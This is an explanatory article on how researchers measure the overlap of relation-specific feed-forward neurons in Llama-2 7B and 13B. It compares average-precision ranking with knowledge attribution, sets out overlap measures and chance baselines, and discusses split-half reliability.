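# Neuron overlap across factual relations in language models: how it is measured and why it differs between model sizes

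## What do "relation", "neuron" and "overlap" mean here?

Neuron overlap is the number of internal components that a language model appears to use for two different kinds of fact. A model such as Llama-2, which Meta released in 2023 in several sizes, can name a company's chief executive or the country where a landmark stands using only the numerical weights it acquired in training. To locate this knowledge, researchers pick out the set of components whose outputs are most closely associated with each kind of fact. They then count the components that each pair of sets shares and arrange the counts in a table called the overlap matrix.

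Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models*, made one such matrix for each of two sizes of Llama-2, covering twelve kinds of fact. One model has about 7 billion weights (7B) and the other about 13 billion (13B). The two matrices are very different. Explaining why requires first defining "relation", "neuron" and "overlap", of which "neuron" is the hardest to define.

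### Facts as triples

Researchers write this kind of fact as a triple, such as (NVIDIA, company_ceo, Jensen Huang). NVIDIA is the subject, Jensen Huang is the object, and company_ceo is the relation, the type of link between them. The relation is the same for any other company and its chief executive. Terms vary slightly between papers. *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (Dai, Dong and colleagues, 2021) uses "head entity" for the subject and "tail entity" for the object, as in (Ireland, capital, Dublin).

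To test a model on a triple, an experimenter leaves out the object and turns the rest into a prompt. For the NVIDIA triple, Liu and colleagues use "The CEO of NVIDIA is? Answer:" and let the model produce two tokens (words or fragments of words). They count the answer as right if those tokens match the first two tokens of "Jensen Huang".

They used the twelve relations that have more than 300 facts each in a dataset of 25 relations that Hernandez and colleagues published in 2024. Six of the twelve concern people (father, mother, occupation, instrument, sport and playing position), two concern companies, and two concern landmarks. The remaining two link a product to its maker and a star to its constellation.

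A relation here is a label that people gave to a group of facts, and a model does not necessarily group the facts the same way. For example, *Rethinking Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models* found no strong set of neurons for product_company, but disabling the neurons it found for the narrower relation car_company had a substantially stronger effect. The paper attributes this to the mixture of things that product_company groups together, rather than to a failure of the search.

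### What a feed-forward block does

Llama-2 is a transformer, the standard design for language models. It represents each token of the prompt as a vector, a list of 4,096 numbers in the 7B model and 5,120 in the 13B, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward block, which processes each token's vector separately. Both blocks add their results to the token's vector, which researchers call the residual stream.

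Let x be the vector that enters a feed-forward block. The block computes

down(SiLU(gate(x)) × up(x))

where gate, up and down are matrices (grids of learned weights) and × multiplies two lists position by position. In the 7B model, the gate matrix turns the 4,096 numbers of x into 11,008 new ones, and the up matrix turns the same x into another 11,008. The function SiLU then replaces each gate number g with g × σ(g), where σ, the sigmoid function, climbs smoothly from 0 to 1 as g grows. A strongly negative g comes out close to 0. For a large positive g the response stays roughly linear, which is the "open positive tail" in the title of *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026). The block multiplies the two lists together, and the down matrix turns the 11,008 products back into 4,096 numbers for the residual stream. This gated arrangement goes by the name SwiGLU, and *Understanding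 Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) lists Llama among the models that use it.

A hidden unit is one of the 11,008 inner positions. It has a gate vector, an up vector and an output vector, each with 4,096 weights. The model takes the dot product of x with the gate vector and with the up vector, applies SiLU to the gate result, and multiplies the two numbers together. The block then scales the output vector by this product and adds it to the residual stream. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) calls the gate and up vectors "readers" and the output vector the "writer".

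For example, if a unit's gate value on a prompt is 3 and its up value is 2, SiLU turns the 3 into about 2.86, and multiplying that by the up value gives about 5.72. The block then adds 5.72 times the unit's output vector to the stream. If the gate value were −3 instead, the product would be about −0.28, and the unit would contribute very little.

Liu and colleagues search only the feed-forward blocks, citing an older line of work that treats these blocks as a memory. In that work, Dai and colleagues studied BERT, an earlier model whose blocks have no gate, and treated the first matrix as a set of keys that match an input and the second as the values that a match retrieves. However, Popovič and Färber (2026), in *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, found that the contributions of single attention heads, the parallel parts of an attention block, work comparatively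 well as inputs to a simple classifier that tells relations apart. Two relations could therefore share many attention components without a count of feed-forward neurons showing it.

### Two meanings of "neuron"

In most of this literature, a neuron is a hidden unit. Avrahamy and colleagues define it as one index in the inner layer together with its three vectors. The "knowledge neurons" that Dai and colleagues look for in BERT are also positions in the inner layer.

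Liu and colleagues use a wider definition. They count every column of each weight matrix as a neuron, since a column turns an input vector into one output number. A hidden unit's gate value and up value therefore count as two separate neurons, and each of the 4,096 numbers that leave the block is also a neuron. For the 7B model this gives 32 × (11,008 + 11,008 + 4,096) = 835,584 neurons, compared with 32 × 11,008 = 352,256 hidden units.

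| | Llama-2 7B | Llama-2 13B |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 32 | 40 |
| Gate values per layer | 11,008 | 13,824 |
| Up values per layer | 11,008 | 13,824 |
| Down values per layer | 4,096 | 5,120 |
| Neurons, as Liu and colleagues count them | 835,584 | 1,310,720 |
| Hidden units | 352,256 | 552,960 |

The layer numbers and neuron totals come from the paper's February 2025 preprint, and the widths give exactly those totals. The hidden-unit counts come from simple multiplication, not from the paper.

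On the wider definition, about one neuron in six comes from the down matrix. Each of these is a single coordinate of the block's output rather than a hidden unit, and all the layer's hidden units feed into it. Avrahamy and colleagues also refer to columns of this matrix, but they write it transposed, so their columns differ from the preprint's. With the 7B widths, a column in the preprint holds the 11,008 weights through which all the hidden units affect one output coordinate, while a column in Avrahamy and colleagues holds the 4,096 weights through which one hidden unit affects the whole output.

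The definition of "neuron" changes what overlap counts. Suppose a hidden unit's gate value ranks among the top neurons for company_ceo, while its up value ranks among the top neurons for company_hq. Under the wider definition, the two relations share no neuron in that unit. But setting either value to zero makes the unit's output zero, because SiLU(0) = 0 and the output is the product of SiLU(gate) and up. The wider definition can also overcount, because a single shared unit adds two to the overlap if both its values rank high for both relations.

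In a side experiment in the preprint, Liu and colleagues repeated their selection on the 7B model with neurons from one matrix at a time, again taking the top 3,000. Disabling the gate neurons had effects similar to disabling those from the full feed-forward selection, whereas disabling the up neurons had little effect on most relations. Setting either a gate or an up neuron to zero silences its hidden unit, so the difference must come from which units the ranking selected. *Rethinking Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models* likewise reports that the results depend on which internal signal researchers use to search for neurons.

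### Why neurons might be shared, and how to switch them off

A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated things, such as French place names and baseball scores. Avrahamy and colleagues consider this typical of model components, and *Neurons Speak in Ranges* reports polysemantic behaviour even in neurons that stand out strongly for one concept. So a neuron may belong to the sets of two relations because the relations have something in common, or because the neuron happens to respond to two unrelated things.

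Superposition is a proposed explanation for neurons that take part in many features. A model that represents more features than it has neurons can spread each feature over many neurons, so that each neuron is shared by many features. The claim that a larger model will share its neurons less needs separate evidence.

Ablation means fixing the outputs of chosen neurons, usually at zero, to see what the model can no longer do. Liu and colleagues zero 3,000 chosenneurons at once and compare the damage with that from zeroing 3,000 random neurons, which barely changes accuracy. Dai and colleagues found about four neurons per fact in BERT, and zeroing those lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29% on average.

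The two studies differ in model, search method and scale, so we can't conclude from their numbers that BERT stores facts in fewer places. In the EMNLP version of their paper, from November 2025, Liu and colleagues conclude that many neurons contribute jointly to the facts of a relation and that no single neuron fully encodes a fact.

### Reading an overlap matrix

An overlap matrix has a row and a column for every relation. The example below uses made-up numbers for three relations that are not among the twelve, with the 100 highest-ranking neurons kept for each.

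| | country_capital | country_currency | song_composer |
|---|---|---|---|
| country_capital | 100 | 40 | 5 |
| country_currency | 40 | 100 | 8 |
| song_composer | 5 | 8 | 100 |

The first row shows that, of the 100 neurons for country_capital, 40 are also among the 100 for country_currency and 5 are among the 100 for song_composer. The diagonal entries are all 100 because they compare each set with itself. The table is symmetric because the order of two relations doesn't change which neurons they share. Three relations therefore give three separate pairwise overlaps, and twelve relations give 66. Some papers divide the overlap by the size of the set and would report the largest overlap here as 40% or 0.40.

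The two country relations might share a mechanism, but the counts in this table are limited evidence for it. The 5 neurons and the 8 neurons in the last row could be largely the same or entirely different, so the table doesn't show whether any neuron belongs to all three sets. A neuron that ranks first for one relation and hundredth for another also counts the same as one that ranks first for both. Whether 5 is a lot depends on how many neurons the researcher had to choose from.

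Researchers hope to learn from such a table, among other things, whether a model reuses components across relations. Answering company_ceo and company_hq prompts begins with recognising a company in both cases, so the two might naturally use some of the same neurons. Work with other methods makes reuse plausible. *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models* (2025) examines relation decoders, simple mappings from a model's representation of a subject to the matching object, and finds that they share properties across relations instead of acting as isolated mappings.

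The other, practical question is whether changing one relation will disturb another. Dai and colleagues tried updating single facts and erasing whole relations by altering the weights attached to their knowledge neurons, and they report a moderate influence on the model's other knowledge. If overlap predicted such side effects, anyone planning an edit could check the matrix first. But overlap would be an imperfect predictor, because the matrix holds one number for each pair of relations, while the damage can depend on which relation is changed. Disabling the neurons for one relation might ruin a second, while disabling the second's neurons leaves the first almost intact.

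The answers to both questions also depend on how the neurons are selected. Dai and colleagues used two methods to select neurons in BERT, each of which found about four per fact. When they used their own method, which scores a neuron by how much it contributes to the right answer, two facts from different relations shared 0.09 neurons on average. The average was 1.92 for the same facts when they used a simpler baseline, which scores a neuron by how active it is.

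## How is the set of neurons for one relation found?

Liu and colleagues look for neurons whose outputs are higher on prompts about one relation than on prompts about other relations. They score every feed-forward neuron by how well its output separates the two groups of prompts, and keep the 3,000 highest-scoring neurons as the set for the relation. The settings described here come from the February 2025 preprint, which they revised that October for the EMNLP conference.

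### From facts to prompts

The facts and the English question templates come from the dataset of Hernandez and colleagues. Inserting a subject into a template gives a prompt such as "Elbe is on the continent of? Answer:" or "Ronald Reagan's father is named? Answer:". Some relations have two templates. For example, person_occupation has "Martin Burrell works as a?" and "By profession, Martin Burrell is a?".

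For each of the twelve relations, Liu and colleagues set aside 50 randomly chosen facts and use the rest to search for neurons. They later test whether disabling the neurons they found also harms the model's performance on the held-out facts. Within a relation, no subject appears in both groups, so neurons that respond only to particular companies or people from the search can't explain such harm. For company_ceo, a neuron that responds to any company name could still explain it, because the held-out facts are also about companies.

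They then run the model on every search prompt and discard those it answers wrongly. They reason that the model uses relation neurons to produce the right object, so these neurons should be active when the answer is right. Only the first two tokens count, so the model only has to begin a long name correctly. Because Llama-2 7B and 13B get different questions right, their neuron sets can come from partly different prompts.

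### Scoring a neuron by average precision

The prompts that pass this check are the positive examples for their relation. For the contrast set, Liu and colleagues randomly draw four times as many prompts from the other eleven relations. If the model answered 200 company_ceo prompts correctly, for example, the contrast set would be 800 prompts about landmarks, stars, athletes and so on. In preliminary runs, they drew different contrast prompts from the same pool and found that the selected neurons changed little.

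A neuron produces one output for each token of a prompt. Averaging these outputs, excluding the padding that brings short prompts up to a common length, gives each neuron one number per prompt. The 200 positive and 800 contrast prompts therefore yield 1,000 numbers for each of the 835,584 neurons in the 7B model.

The score is average precision (AP), which measures how close the positives come to the top when the prompts are sorted by the neuron's output, highest first. The precision at each positive is the share of prompts from the top of the list through that one that are positive, and AP is the mean of these precisions. The example below uses made-up outputs for two company_ceo prompts and eight contrast prompts.

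| Rank | Neuron's average output | Relation of the prompt | Precision at each positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 | company_ceo | 1/1 = 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.8 | star_constellation | |
| 3 | 1.5 | company_ceo | 2/3 = 0.67 |
| 4 to 10 | below 1.5 | other relations | |

The AP is (1/1 + 2/3)/2 = 0.83. It would be 1 if both positives were at the top, and (1/9 + 2/10)/2 = 0.16 if both were at the bottom. On a long list, a neuron that has nothing to do with the relation scores about 0.20, because one prompt in five is positive.

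Ten prompts would be far too few for a real search. A random ordering puts both positives at the top once in 45 times, so if all 835,584 neurons responded at random, about 18,600 of them would get a perfect score. With hundreds of positives, a perfect score by chance is practically impossible. Liu and colleagues set their threshold of 300 facts for reliability.

AP depends only on the order of a neuron's outputs. A neuron that outputs 0.02 on every company_ceo prompt and 0.01 on every other prompt scores 1, and so does a neuron that outputs 20 and 1 on the same prompts. A high score therefore means that the neuron reliably separates the relation's prompts from the others, but not that it contributes much to the residual stream.

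The score also depends on the direction of the difference, so a neuron whose output is always lowest on company_ceo prompts gets the worst possible score, even though it separates them perfectly from other prompts. This matters most for up values, because a strongly negative up value can change a block's output as much as a strongly positive one. The ranking will tend to miss hidden units that act on a relation through strongly negative up values.

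### Why 3,000 neurons?

Liu and colleagues rank the neurons by AP and keep the top 3,000, which is 0.36% of the feed-forward neurons in the 7B model and 0.23% in the 13B. They consider this enough to cover the relation well without making the set too big, and they support the choice with tests that disable smaller and larger sets.

Using the same number of neurons for every relation makes the overlap counts easy to compare, but it sets no minimum AP. The neuron ranked 3,000th for one relation might distinguish it almost perfectly, while the neuron ranked 3,000th for another might do only slightly better than chance. *Rethinking Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models*, a July 2026 workshop paper that shares three authors with the original study, reports that the number of relevant neurons varies across relations. A fixed cut-off could therefore include weakly associated neurons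 for one relation and leave out useful neurons for another.

Most of the selected neurons are in the middle layers of both models, although person_mother in the 13B model is an exception. Liu and colleagues suggest that by the middle layers a model has combined enough information about words and grammar to represent the relation.

### Where the ranking method came from

The ranking predates the study of relations by several years. *Finding Experts in Transformer Models* (2020) defined an "expert unit" as a neuron that can classify a concept with a given average precision. Suau, Zappella and Apostoloff (2021), in *Self-conditioning Pre-Trained Language Models*, then used such units to steer the text a model writes. Liu and colleagues cite the 2021 paper as the source of their method, under the name Cuadros et al. (2022).

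Suau and colleagues defined each concept with two sets of sentences, one that contains the concept and one that doesn't. This let them separate "lead" the metal from "lead" in a race. For each concept, they ranked GPT-2's neurons by average precision (AP). To make the model write about the concept, they fixed the output of each top-ranked neuron at its average value on sentences that contain the concept.

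In one trial with the concept "bird", Suau and colleagues gave the model the opening "Once upon a time". With 60 neurons fixed, the continuation mentioned house sparrows. With 200 fixed, or 0.048% of the 414,720 they analysed, it deteriorated into repetitions of "bird". This shows that neurons with a high AP can affect what a model writes. It is weaker evidence of what the model loses without them, because Suau and colleagues switched the neurons on, whereas Liu and colleagues switch them off.

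The two studies also summarise a neuron's response to a prompt differently. Suau and colleagues take the highest output over all tokens, whereas Liu and colleagues take the average. Suppose one neuron outputs 0, 0, 0 and 8 on a prompt of four tokens, while another outputs 3 on every token. The first neuron has the higher maximum (8 against 3), but the second has the higher average (3 against 2). Averaging favours neurons that respond throughout the prompt over those that respond strongly to a single token.

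Liu and colleagues adopted the averaging from Kojima and colleagues, who used the same ranking in 2024 to find neurons specific to a language. Most of those neurons were in the first and last few layers, unlike the relation neurons. The same scoring method can therefore find neurons in very different parts of a model, depending on which prompts researchers contrast.

Researchers have since looked for neurons associated with other properties of a prompt. Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Neuron Activation Differential Analysis*, compare activations under better and worse chains of reasoning, then stimulate the neurons they consider critical for reasoning. Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs*, train simple classifiers, called probes, on neurons' outputs and report that as few as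 one neuron can carry the information that a question is ambiguous. Since a property can be readable from so few neurons, a set of 3,000 need not be the smallest that identifies a relation.

### Scoring a neuron by its effect on the answer

Dai and colleagues found knowledge neurons in BERT using a method they call knowledge attribution, which scores each neuron by how much it raises the probability of the right answer.

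BERT fills in a missing word, and they examined hidden units at the position of that word. Let w̄ be the activation of a unit on a prompt, and let P(v) be the probability of the correct answer when the experimenter fixes that unit at the value v. The attribution score is

Attr(w) = w̄ × ∫₀¹ [∂P(αw̄)/∂w] dα

As α goes from 0 to 1, the unit's activation rises from zero to its usual value. The derivative gives the slope of the probability at each point, and the integral averages these slopes. Suppose a unit's activation is 2 and the probability of "Dublin" rises from 0.50 to 0.62 as the activation goes from 0 to 2. The average slope is 0.06, so the attribution is 2 × 0.06 = 0.12. If only this unit is varied, the score is P(w̄) − P(0), the probability lost by setting the unit to zero. Using only the slope at full activation could miss a unit whose effect had already levelled off. Dai and colleagues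 approximate the integral with 20 steps.

The dataset has 27,738 facts across 34 relations, with an average of 8.63 prompt templates per relation. For each prompt, the method keeps the neurons that score more than a fifth of the highest score. It then compares different wordings of the same fact, since a neuron that matters for only one wording may be responding to its vocabulary or grammar. At first, it keeps the neurons shared by more than 70% of a fact's prompts. It then adjusts this percentage for each relation until the average number of neurons per fact is between two and five.

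The average of 4.13 units per fact therefore depends partly on the procedure, so it isn't an independent measurement of how many units BERT needs to store a fact.

Dai and colleagues adjusted the percentage in the same way for the simpler baseline, which scores a unit by its activation, so both methods give sets of about the same size.

| | Knowledge attribution | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| Average units per fact | 4.13 | 3.96 |
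| Units shared by two facts of the same relation | 1.23 | 2.85 |
| Units shared by two facts of different relations | 0.09 | 1.92 |
| Change in probability of the right answer when the units are set to zero | −29.03% | −1.47% |
| Change when their activations are doubled | +31.17% | −1.27% |

Two facts of different relations share about 2% of the neurons in a set when knowledge attribution selects the neurons, and almost half when activation is the score. Both columns use the same model and facts, so the difference comes from the selection method. Two overlap matrices made with different methods could likewise differ greatly without any difference between the models.

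The bottom rows of the table suggest that the counts diverge because the units chosen by activation are active on almost any text, so they turn up in the sets of many different facts. These units also have little effect on the answer. Their average activation was 2.47 on texts containing both the subject and the object of a fact, with the object hidden, and 2.24 on random texts. For the units chosen by knowledge attribution, the averages were 0.485 and −0.018.

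We can't use these activation figures to predict the overlap under AP, even though AP is also calculated from neurons' outputs. AP compares each relation with others, so a neuron that is equally active on all prompts scores about 0.20 and is excluded. This removes the always-active neurons that inflate the activation counts, but AP does not measure whether the remaining neurons affect the answer.

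### Overlap between school subjects

Chen, Dejl and Toni (2025), in *Identifying Query-Relevant Neurons in Large Language Models for Long-Form Texts*, extended knowledge attribution to the version of Llama-2 7B trained to follow instructions. Their method turns every question into a multiple-choice question, so the model answers with a single letter even when the full answer is long. They vary the wording and shuffle the options to reduce the influence of any particular letter.

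They first calculate each hidden unit's attribution through its up value, which they found gave better results than the gate. Next, they lower the scores of units that turn up for many questions. They multiply a unit's attribution by

log(number of questions / (number of questions whose set contains the unit + 1))

If a unit were found for 5 of 500 questions, its attribution would be multiplied by log(500/6), or about 4.4 with natural logarithms. If it were found for 100 of them, the factor would be only about 1.6. Chen and colleagues keep the 20 highest-scoring units for each question, then remove any that occur in more than 30% of the questions' sets. The removed units are associated with common words, punctuation and option letters such as "B" and "C". On average, 12 to 17 units per question remain.

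These corrections make a large difference. Chen and colleagues set the chosen units to zero and compared the effect on the questions the units came from with the effect on unrelated questions. For school subjects, the ratio was 1.0 when plain knowledge attribution chose the units, meaning they mattered no more for their own questions than for others. With the full method, the ratio was 5.6. Scoring neurons by influence is therefore not enough to find those specific to a topic, since some units influence the answer to nearly every multiple-choice question.

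To measure overlap between domains, they pooled the units found for all questions in a school subject and counted those that two subjects shared. They did this for six subjects (biology, physics, chemistry, mathematics, computer science and geography) and for six languages. Geography and biology had a relatively high overlap, as did Chinese and Japanese. To their surprise, school subjects shared more units with each other than languages did. They take this as a sign that single neurons tend to store concepts from several subjects.

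However, their method penalised units that recur across questions before they counted the overlap. The counts show which subjects share more than others after this penalty, but not how much the model shares in total. The penalty may also have affected the comparison with languages, because their language questions cover the same five relations, such as employer and birthplace, in every language. A unit that serves one of these relations in all six languages would recur across many questions and lose part of its score. Liu and colleagues, whose method has no such penalty, found that disabling relation neurons identified with English prompts also lowered accuracy in most of the other languages they tested.

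### Association with a topic or influence on an answer?

The three methods differ in what they look for, and also in what they count as a neuron and how many they keep.

| | Liu and colleagues | Dai and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama-2 7B and 13B | BERT | Llama-2 7B, instruction-tuned |
| One set for each | relation | fact | question |
| Neuron | any feed-forward matrix output | hidden unit | hidden unit |
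| Score | how well its output separates the relation from others | how much it raises the probability of the answer | the same, reduced if it recurs across questions |
| Size of set | 3,000 | about 4 | about 12 to 17 |

A neuron can be associated with a relation without influencing the answer. For example, a neuron that responds to the word "CEO" but has no effect on later layers would get a high AP because it separates company_ceo prompts from others very well, yet its attribution would be close to zero. Conversely, a neuron that raises the probability of "Detroit" could get a high attribution for the fact that Cadillac has its headquarters in Detroit. It would still get a low AP for company_hq if it were inactive on the many prompts with other answers.

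AP does not measure a neuron's influence, even after Liu and colleagues discard the prompts the model answers wrongly. They draw the contrast prompts from the other relations' prompt sets, which they filter in the same way. Both groups therefore contain only correctly answered prompts, so AP cannot rank a neuron higher for helping the model answer correctly.

Ablating the selected neurons afterwards tests their influence. For most relations, this harms performance on held-out facts far more than ablating random neurons does, so the set must contain neurons that matter, but the test doesn't identify which ones. A few hundred might account for most of the effect while the rest merely respond to the same prompts.

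One practical reason to start with association is that it takes less compute. AP needs only the outputs a model produces as it processes each prompt, while attribution requires calculating gradients repeatedly. Dai and colleagues needed 13.3 seconds on average to find the units for one fact in BERT, and Chen and colleagues needed about 120 seconds per question in Llama-2 7B.

An overlap matrix based on AP gives every shared neuron the same weight, whether or not it influences the answer. Much of the overlap between company_ceo and company_hq could come from neurons that respond to company names, even if the model used separate neurons to produce the CEO's name and the headquarters city.

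## How is overlap measured, and how much would chance produce?

Once each relation has its set of neurons, we can count the neurons that two sets share. Whether that count is large depends on the size of the sets, how many neurons randomly selected sets would share, and how consistently the method finds the same neurons when it searches for one relation twice.

### Counts, shares and the Jaccard index

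Suppose two sets contain *a* and *b* neurons and share *s* of them. Researchers report the overlap in several ways, which can lead to different conclusions when the sets differ in size. The table compares two made-up pairs of sets.

| Measure | Formula | a = 3,000, b = 300, s = 240 | a = 1,000, b = 1,000, s = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw count | s | 240 | 200 |
| Share of the first set | s/a | 8% | 20% |
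| Share of the second set | s/b | 80% | 20% |
| Overlap coefficient | s/(the smaller of a and b) | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Jaccard index | s/(a + b − s) | 0.08 | 0.11 |

The overlap coefficient is four times as high for the first pair, yet the Jaccard index is higher for the second. The Jaccard index divides the number of shared neurons by the number in either set, so a difference in set size lowers it. With sets of 3,000 and 300, it can't exceed 0.10, even if the smaller set lies entirely inside the larger. In that case the overlap coefficient would be 1, although 2,700 neurons belong only to the larger set.

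Dividing the number of shared neurons by the size of one set gives a directional measure, because the result depends on which set is the denominator. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *How do Large Language Models Handle Multilingualism?*, use this measure for neurons associated with languages. They keep every neuron whose removal changes its layer's output by more than a threshold on all the documents in a language, so some languages get larger sets than others. They find that English overlaps relatively little with other languages and infer that it has many neurons of its own. Readers need the set sizes to check that inference, because the ratio is also low whenever the set in the denominator is much larger than the other.

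When neuron sets are very small, one or two neurons can change the measured overlap a lot. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) reports that overlap estimates became unstable for languages with few identified neurons.

Because Liu and colleagues keep 3,000 neurons for every relation, the share is the same in both directions and equals the overlap coefficient. The Jaccard index becomes s/(6,000 − s), which ranks pairs in the same order as the raw count s. Two of their published counts for the 7B model convert as follows.

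| Shared neurons | Share of each set | Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|
| 2,053 (person_father and person_mother) | 68% | 0.52 |
| 297 (person_occupation and person_sport_position) | 9.9% | 0.05 |

The order is the same on every measure, but the size of the gap varies. The larger overlap is about seven times the smaller when measured as a count, and ten times when measured as a Jaccard index. A Jaccard index of 0.52 means that the relations share about two thirds of their neurons, not half.

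### What two random sets would share

Suppose a model has N neurons and one relation's set contains k of them. If a second set of k neurons is drawn at random without replacement, each has a probability of k/N of being in the first set, so the expected overlap is k × k/N, or k²/N. For sets of a and b neurons, it is ab/N.

In Llama-2 7B, this gives 3,000²/835,584, or about 10.8 neurons, and in the 13B model, 3,000²/1,310,720, or about 6.9. These figures and the other chance values for Llama-2 below were calculated from the published set sizes and neuron totals, not taken from the preprint. The 13B figure is lower because the larger model has more neurons to choose from. The difference of about four neurons is too small to matter for counts in the hundreds.

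The overlap varies from one random draw to the next. It follows the hypergeometric distribution, which describes drawing without replacement. The probability of exactly x shared neurons is

C(k, x) × C(N − k, k − x) / C(N, k)

where C(n, r) is the number of ways to choose r items from n. The top of the fraction counts the ways to pick x neurons from the first set and the other k − x from outside it. The bottom counts all the ways to pick k neurons. The variance is

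(k²/N) × (1 − k/N) × (N − k)/(N − 1)

and its square root, the standard deviation, is about 3.3 neurons for the 7B model and 2.6 for the 13B. In the 7B model, about 95% of random pairs would share between 5 and 17 neurons.

An overlap of 297 neurons is 28 times the number expected by chance and more than 80 standard deviations above it. But an overlap of 30 neurons, just 1% of each set, would also be almost six standard deviations above it, so exceeding chance is weak evidence of substantial overlap.

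### Why this null is too easy

A null describes what the data would look like without the effect being tested. The calculation above uses a null in which every feed-forward neuron is equally likely to enter a set. However, relation neurons lie mostly in the middle layers, and two sets concentrated in the same layers will share more neurons by chance than this null predicts, even if the neurons within those layers are chosen independently.

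The table shows how much this could matter in the 7B model. Ten layers is an illustrative assumption, because Liu and colleagues plot the distribution across layers but don't list the counts.

| Where both sets lie | Neurons to choose from | Expected overlap | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anywhere in the feed-forward blocks | 835,584 | 10.8 | 3.3 |
| The same 10 of the 32 layers | 261,120 | 34 | 5.8 |
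| The gate matrices of those 10 layers | 110,080 | 82 | 8.8 |

If two relations share 60 neurons, that is 15 standard deviations more than expected under the simplest null model. But if both sets of neurons lie in the gate matrices of the same ten layers, it is about 2.5 standard deviations less than expected. So the same count could suggest more overlap than chance or less, depending on the null model.

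The overlap of 297 is about 24 standard deviations above chance even under the strictest of these three nulls. However, the ratio of overlap to chance falls from 28 to 3.6. This ratio therefore depends heavily on how the researcher calculated chance.

A better calculation treats each matrix in each layer separately. The 7B model has 32 layers with three matrices each, so there are 96 groups of neurons. If a group contains n neurons, with p in the first relation's set and q in the second's, the expected overlap in that group is pq/n. The expected overlap for the whole model is the sum over all 96 groups. For example, if each relation has 300 neurons in the gate matrix of layer 15, the overlap expected by chance there is 300 × 300/11,008, or about 8.2 neurons. Ten such layers give the 82 in the table.

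This stratified calculation can also give a lower figure than the simple one. If two relations use entirely different layers, the expected overlap is zero. Two relations that mostly use different layers could share fewer than 10.8 neurons even if their overlap within each layer is no lower than chance would produce.

A computer can produce the same null by shuffling. For each relation, it replaces the neurons in each matrix of each layer with the same number of random neurons from that matrix. It then counts the overlap between relations and repeats the process perhaps 10,000 times. If the shuffled sets almost never share as many neurons as the real ones, the overlap can't be explained by the neurons being concentrated in the same layers and matrices.

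Shuffling also makes it easier to account for other links between neurons. If a hidden unit's gate and up values tend to enter a set together, shuffling them separately will underestimate how much the overlap varies by chance, so the shuffle can move them as a pair instead.

Comparing every pair among twelve relations takes 66 tests. At the usual 5% threshold, about three of them would look significant even if chance explained every overlap, so the threshold has to be stricter.

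A matrix of pairwise overlaps can also show whether related tasks share more neurons than unrelated ones. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) compared the top 0.1% of neurons for 46 tasks in six models, ranked by estimated influence on the answer. The tasks fall into four domains: language, formal reasoning, social reasoning and physical reasoning. The average Jaccard index was 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. A suitable null for this difference can be built by shuffling the domain labels among the tasks while keeping each task's neuron set fixed.

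Such a test doesn't show whether 3.0% is itself a lot. Two random sets of this size would have an expected Jaccard index of only about 0.05%. Han and colleagues find that the neurons for all four domains concentrate in the same mid-to-late layers, but confining random sets to a quarter of the layers would raise the expected index only to about 0.2%. By this arithmetic, tasks in different domains also share far more neurons than their concentration in the same layers would explain, even though their sets are "largely distinct".

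### How well does a set agree with itself?

The overlap expected by chance is the lower reference point for interpreting a measured overlap. The upper reference point is rarely 100%, because the search would find somewhat different neurons for the same relation if it used different prompts. To measure this split-half reliability, the researcher randomly divides the facts for one relation into two halves, runs the whole search on each half, and counts the neurons that both searches find.

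Suppose, for example, that a relation truly has 3,000 neurons, and each of two searches finds 2,400 of them plus 600 wrong ones scattered across the model. If each search misses neurons at random, the two sets share about 0.8 × 0.8 × 3,000 = 1,920 neurons, or 64%, even though both sets are for the same relation and each is 80% correct.

A second relation that used exactly the same neurons would also show an overlap of about 64%, so this is the ceiling. If it shared only half of its neurons with the first, the expected overlap would be 32%. That is half of the ceiling, but comparing it with 100% would make the relations appear to share only about a third of their neurons.

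*The Illusion of Robustness* (2026), which studies how irrelevant text changes a model's answers, uses two standard formulas to make this correction for correlations. In the first, the correlation between two noisy measurements equals the true correlation multiplied by √(r₁r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are the measurements' reliabilities. The second, the Spearman–Brown formula, estimates the reliability of the full data as 2r/(1 + r), where r is the split-half correlation. On one benchmark, the average split-half correlation was 0.73, which gives an estimated reliability of 0.84 for the full data.

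These formulas don't apply directly to sets of top-ranked neurons. The searches in the example miss neurons at random, but in a real ranking the neurons near the cut-off are the most likely to drop out. It is safer to split each relation's facts in half. A researcher can measure the neuron overlap between one half of the company_ceo facts and one half of the company_hq facts, and compare it with the overlap between the two halves of each relation. Every comparison then uses about the same amount of data.

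Liu and colleagues redrew the contrast prompts but kept the relation's own prompts the same, and they don't report how much the neuron sets changed. A split-half test would change the relation's own prompts too. It would also be demanding, because after 50 facts are held out, a relation with just over 300 facts has at most about 125 for each half.

### A full example from grammar

*Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues, 2026) reports chance, reliability and overlap together. It covers 67 phenomena of English grammar in seven models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion weights. Each phenomenon has 1,000 pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, such as "the cats sleep" and "the cats sleeps".

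They define units as the coordinates of the residual stream after each layer, not as outputs of single feed-forward matrices. They take the absolute value of each unit's activation on the last token and compare grammatical with ungrammatical sentences using a t-test, which measures the difference between two averages relative to the spread of the data. They keep the 1% of units with the highest scores, which is 870 units in the Gemma model they use (34 layers of 2,560 coordinates).

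To measure its reliability, the search was run on two separate halves of 500 pairs. The two resulting sets of units shared between 63% and 95% of their members, depending on the phenomenon, when averaged over the seven models. Random sets would share 1.00% on average, because each unit in one set has a 1% chance of being in the other.

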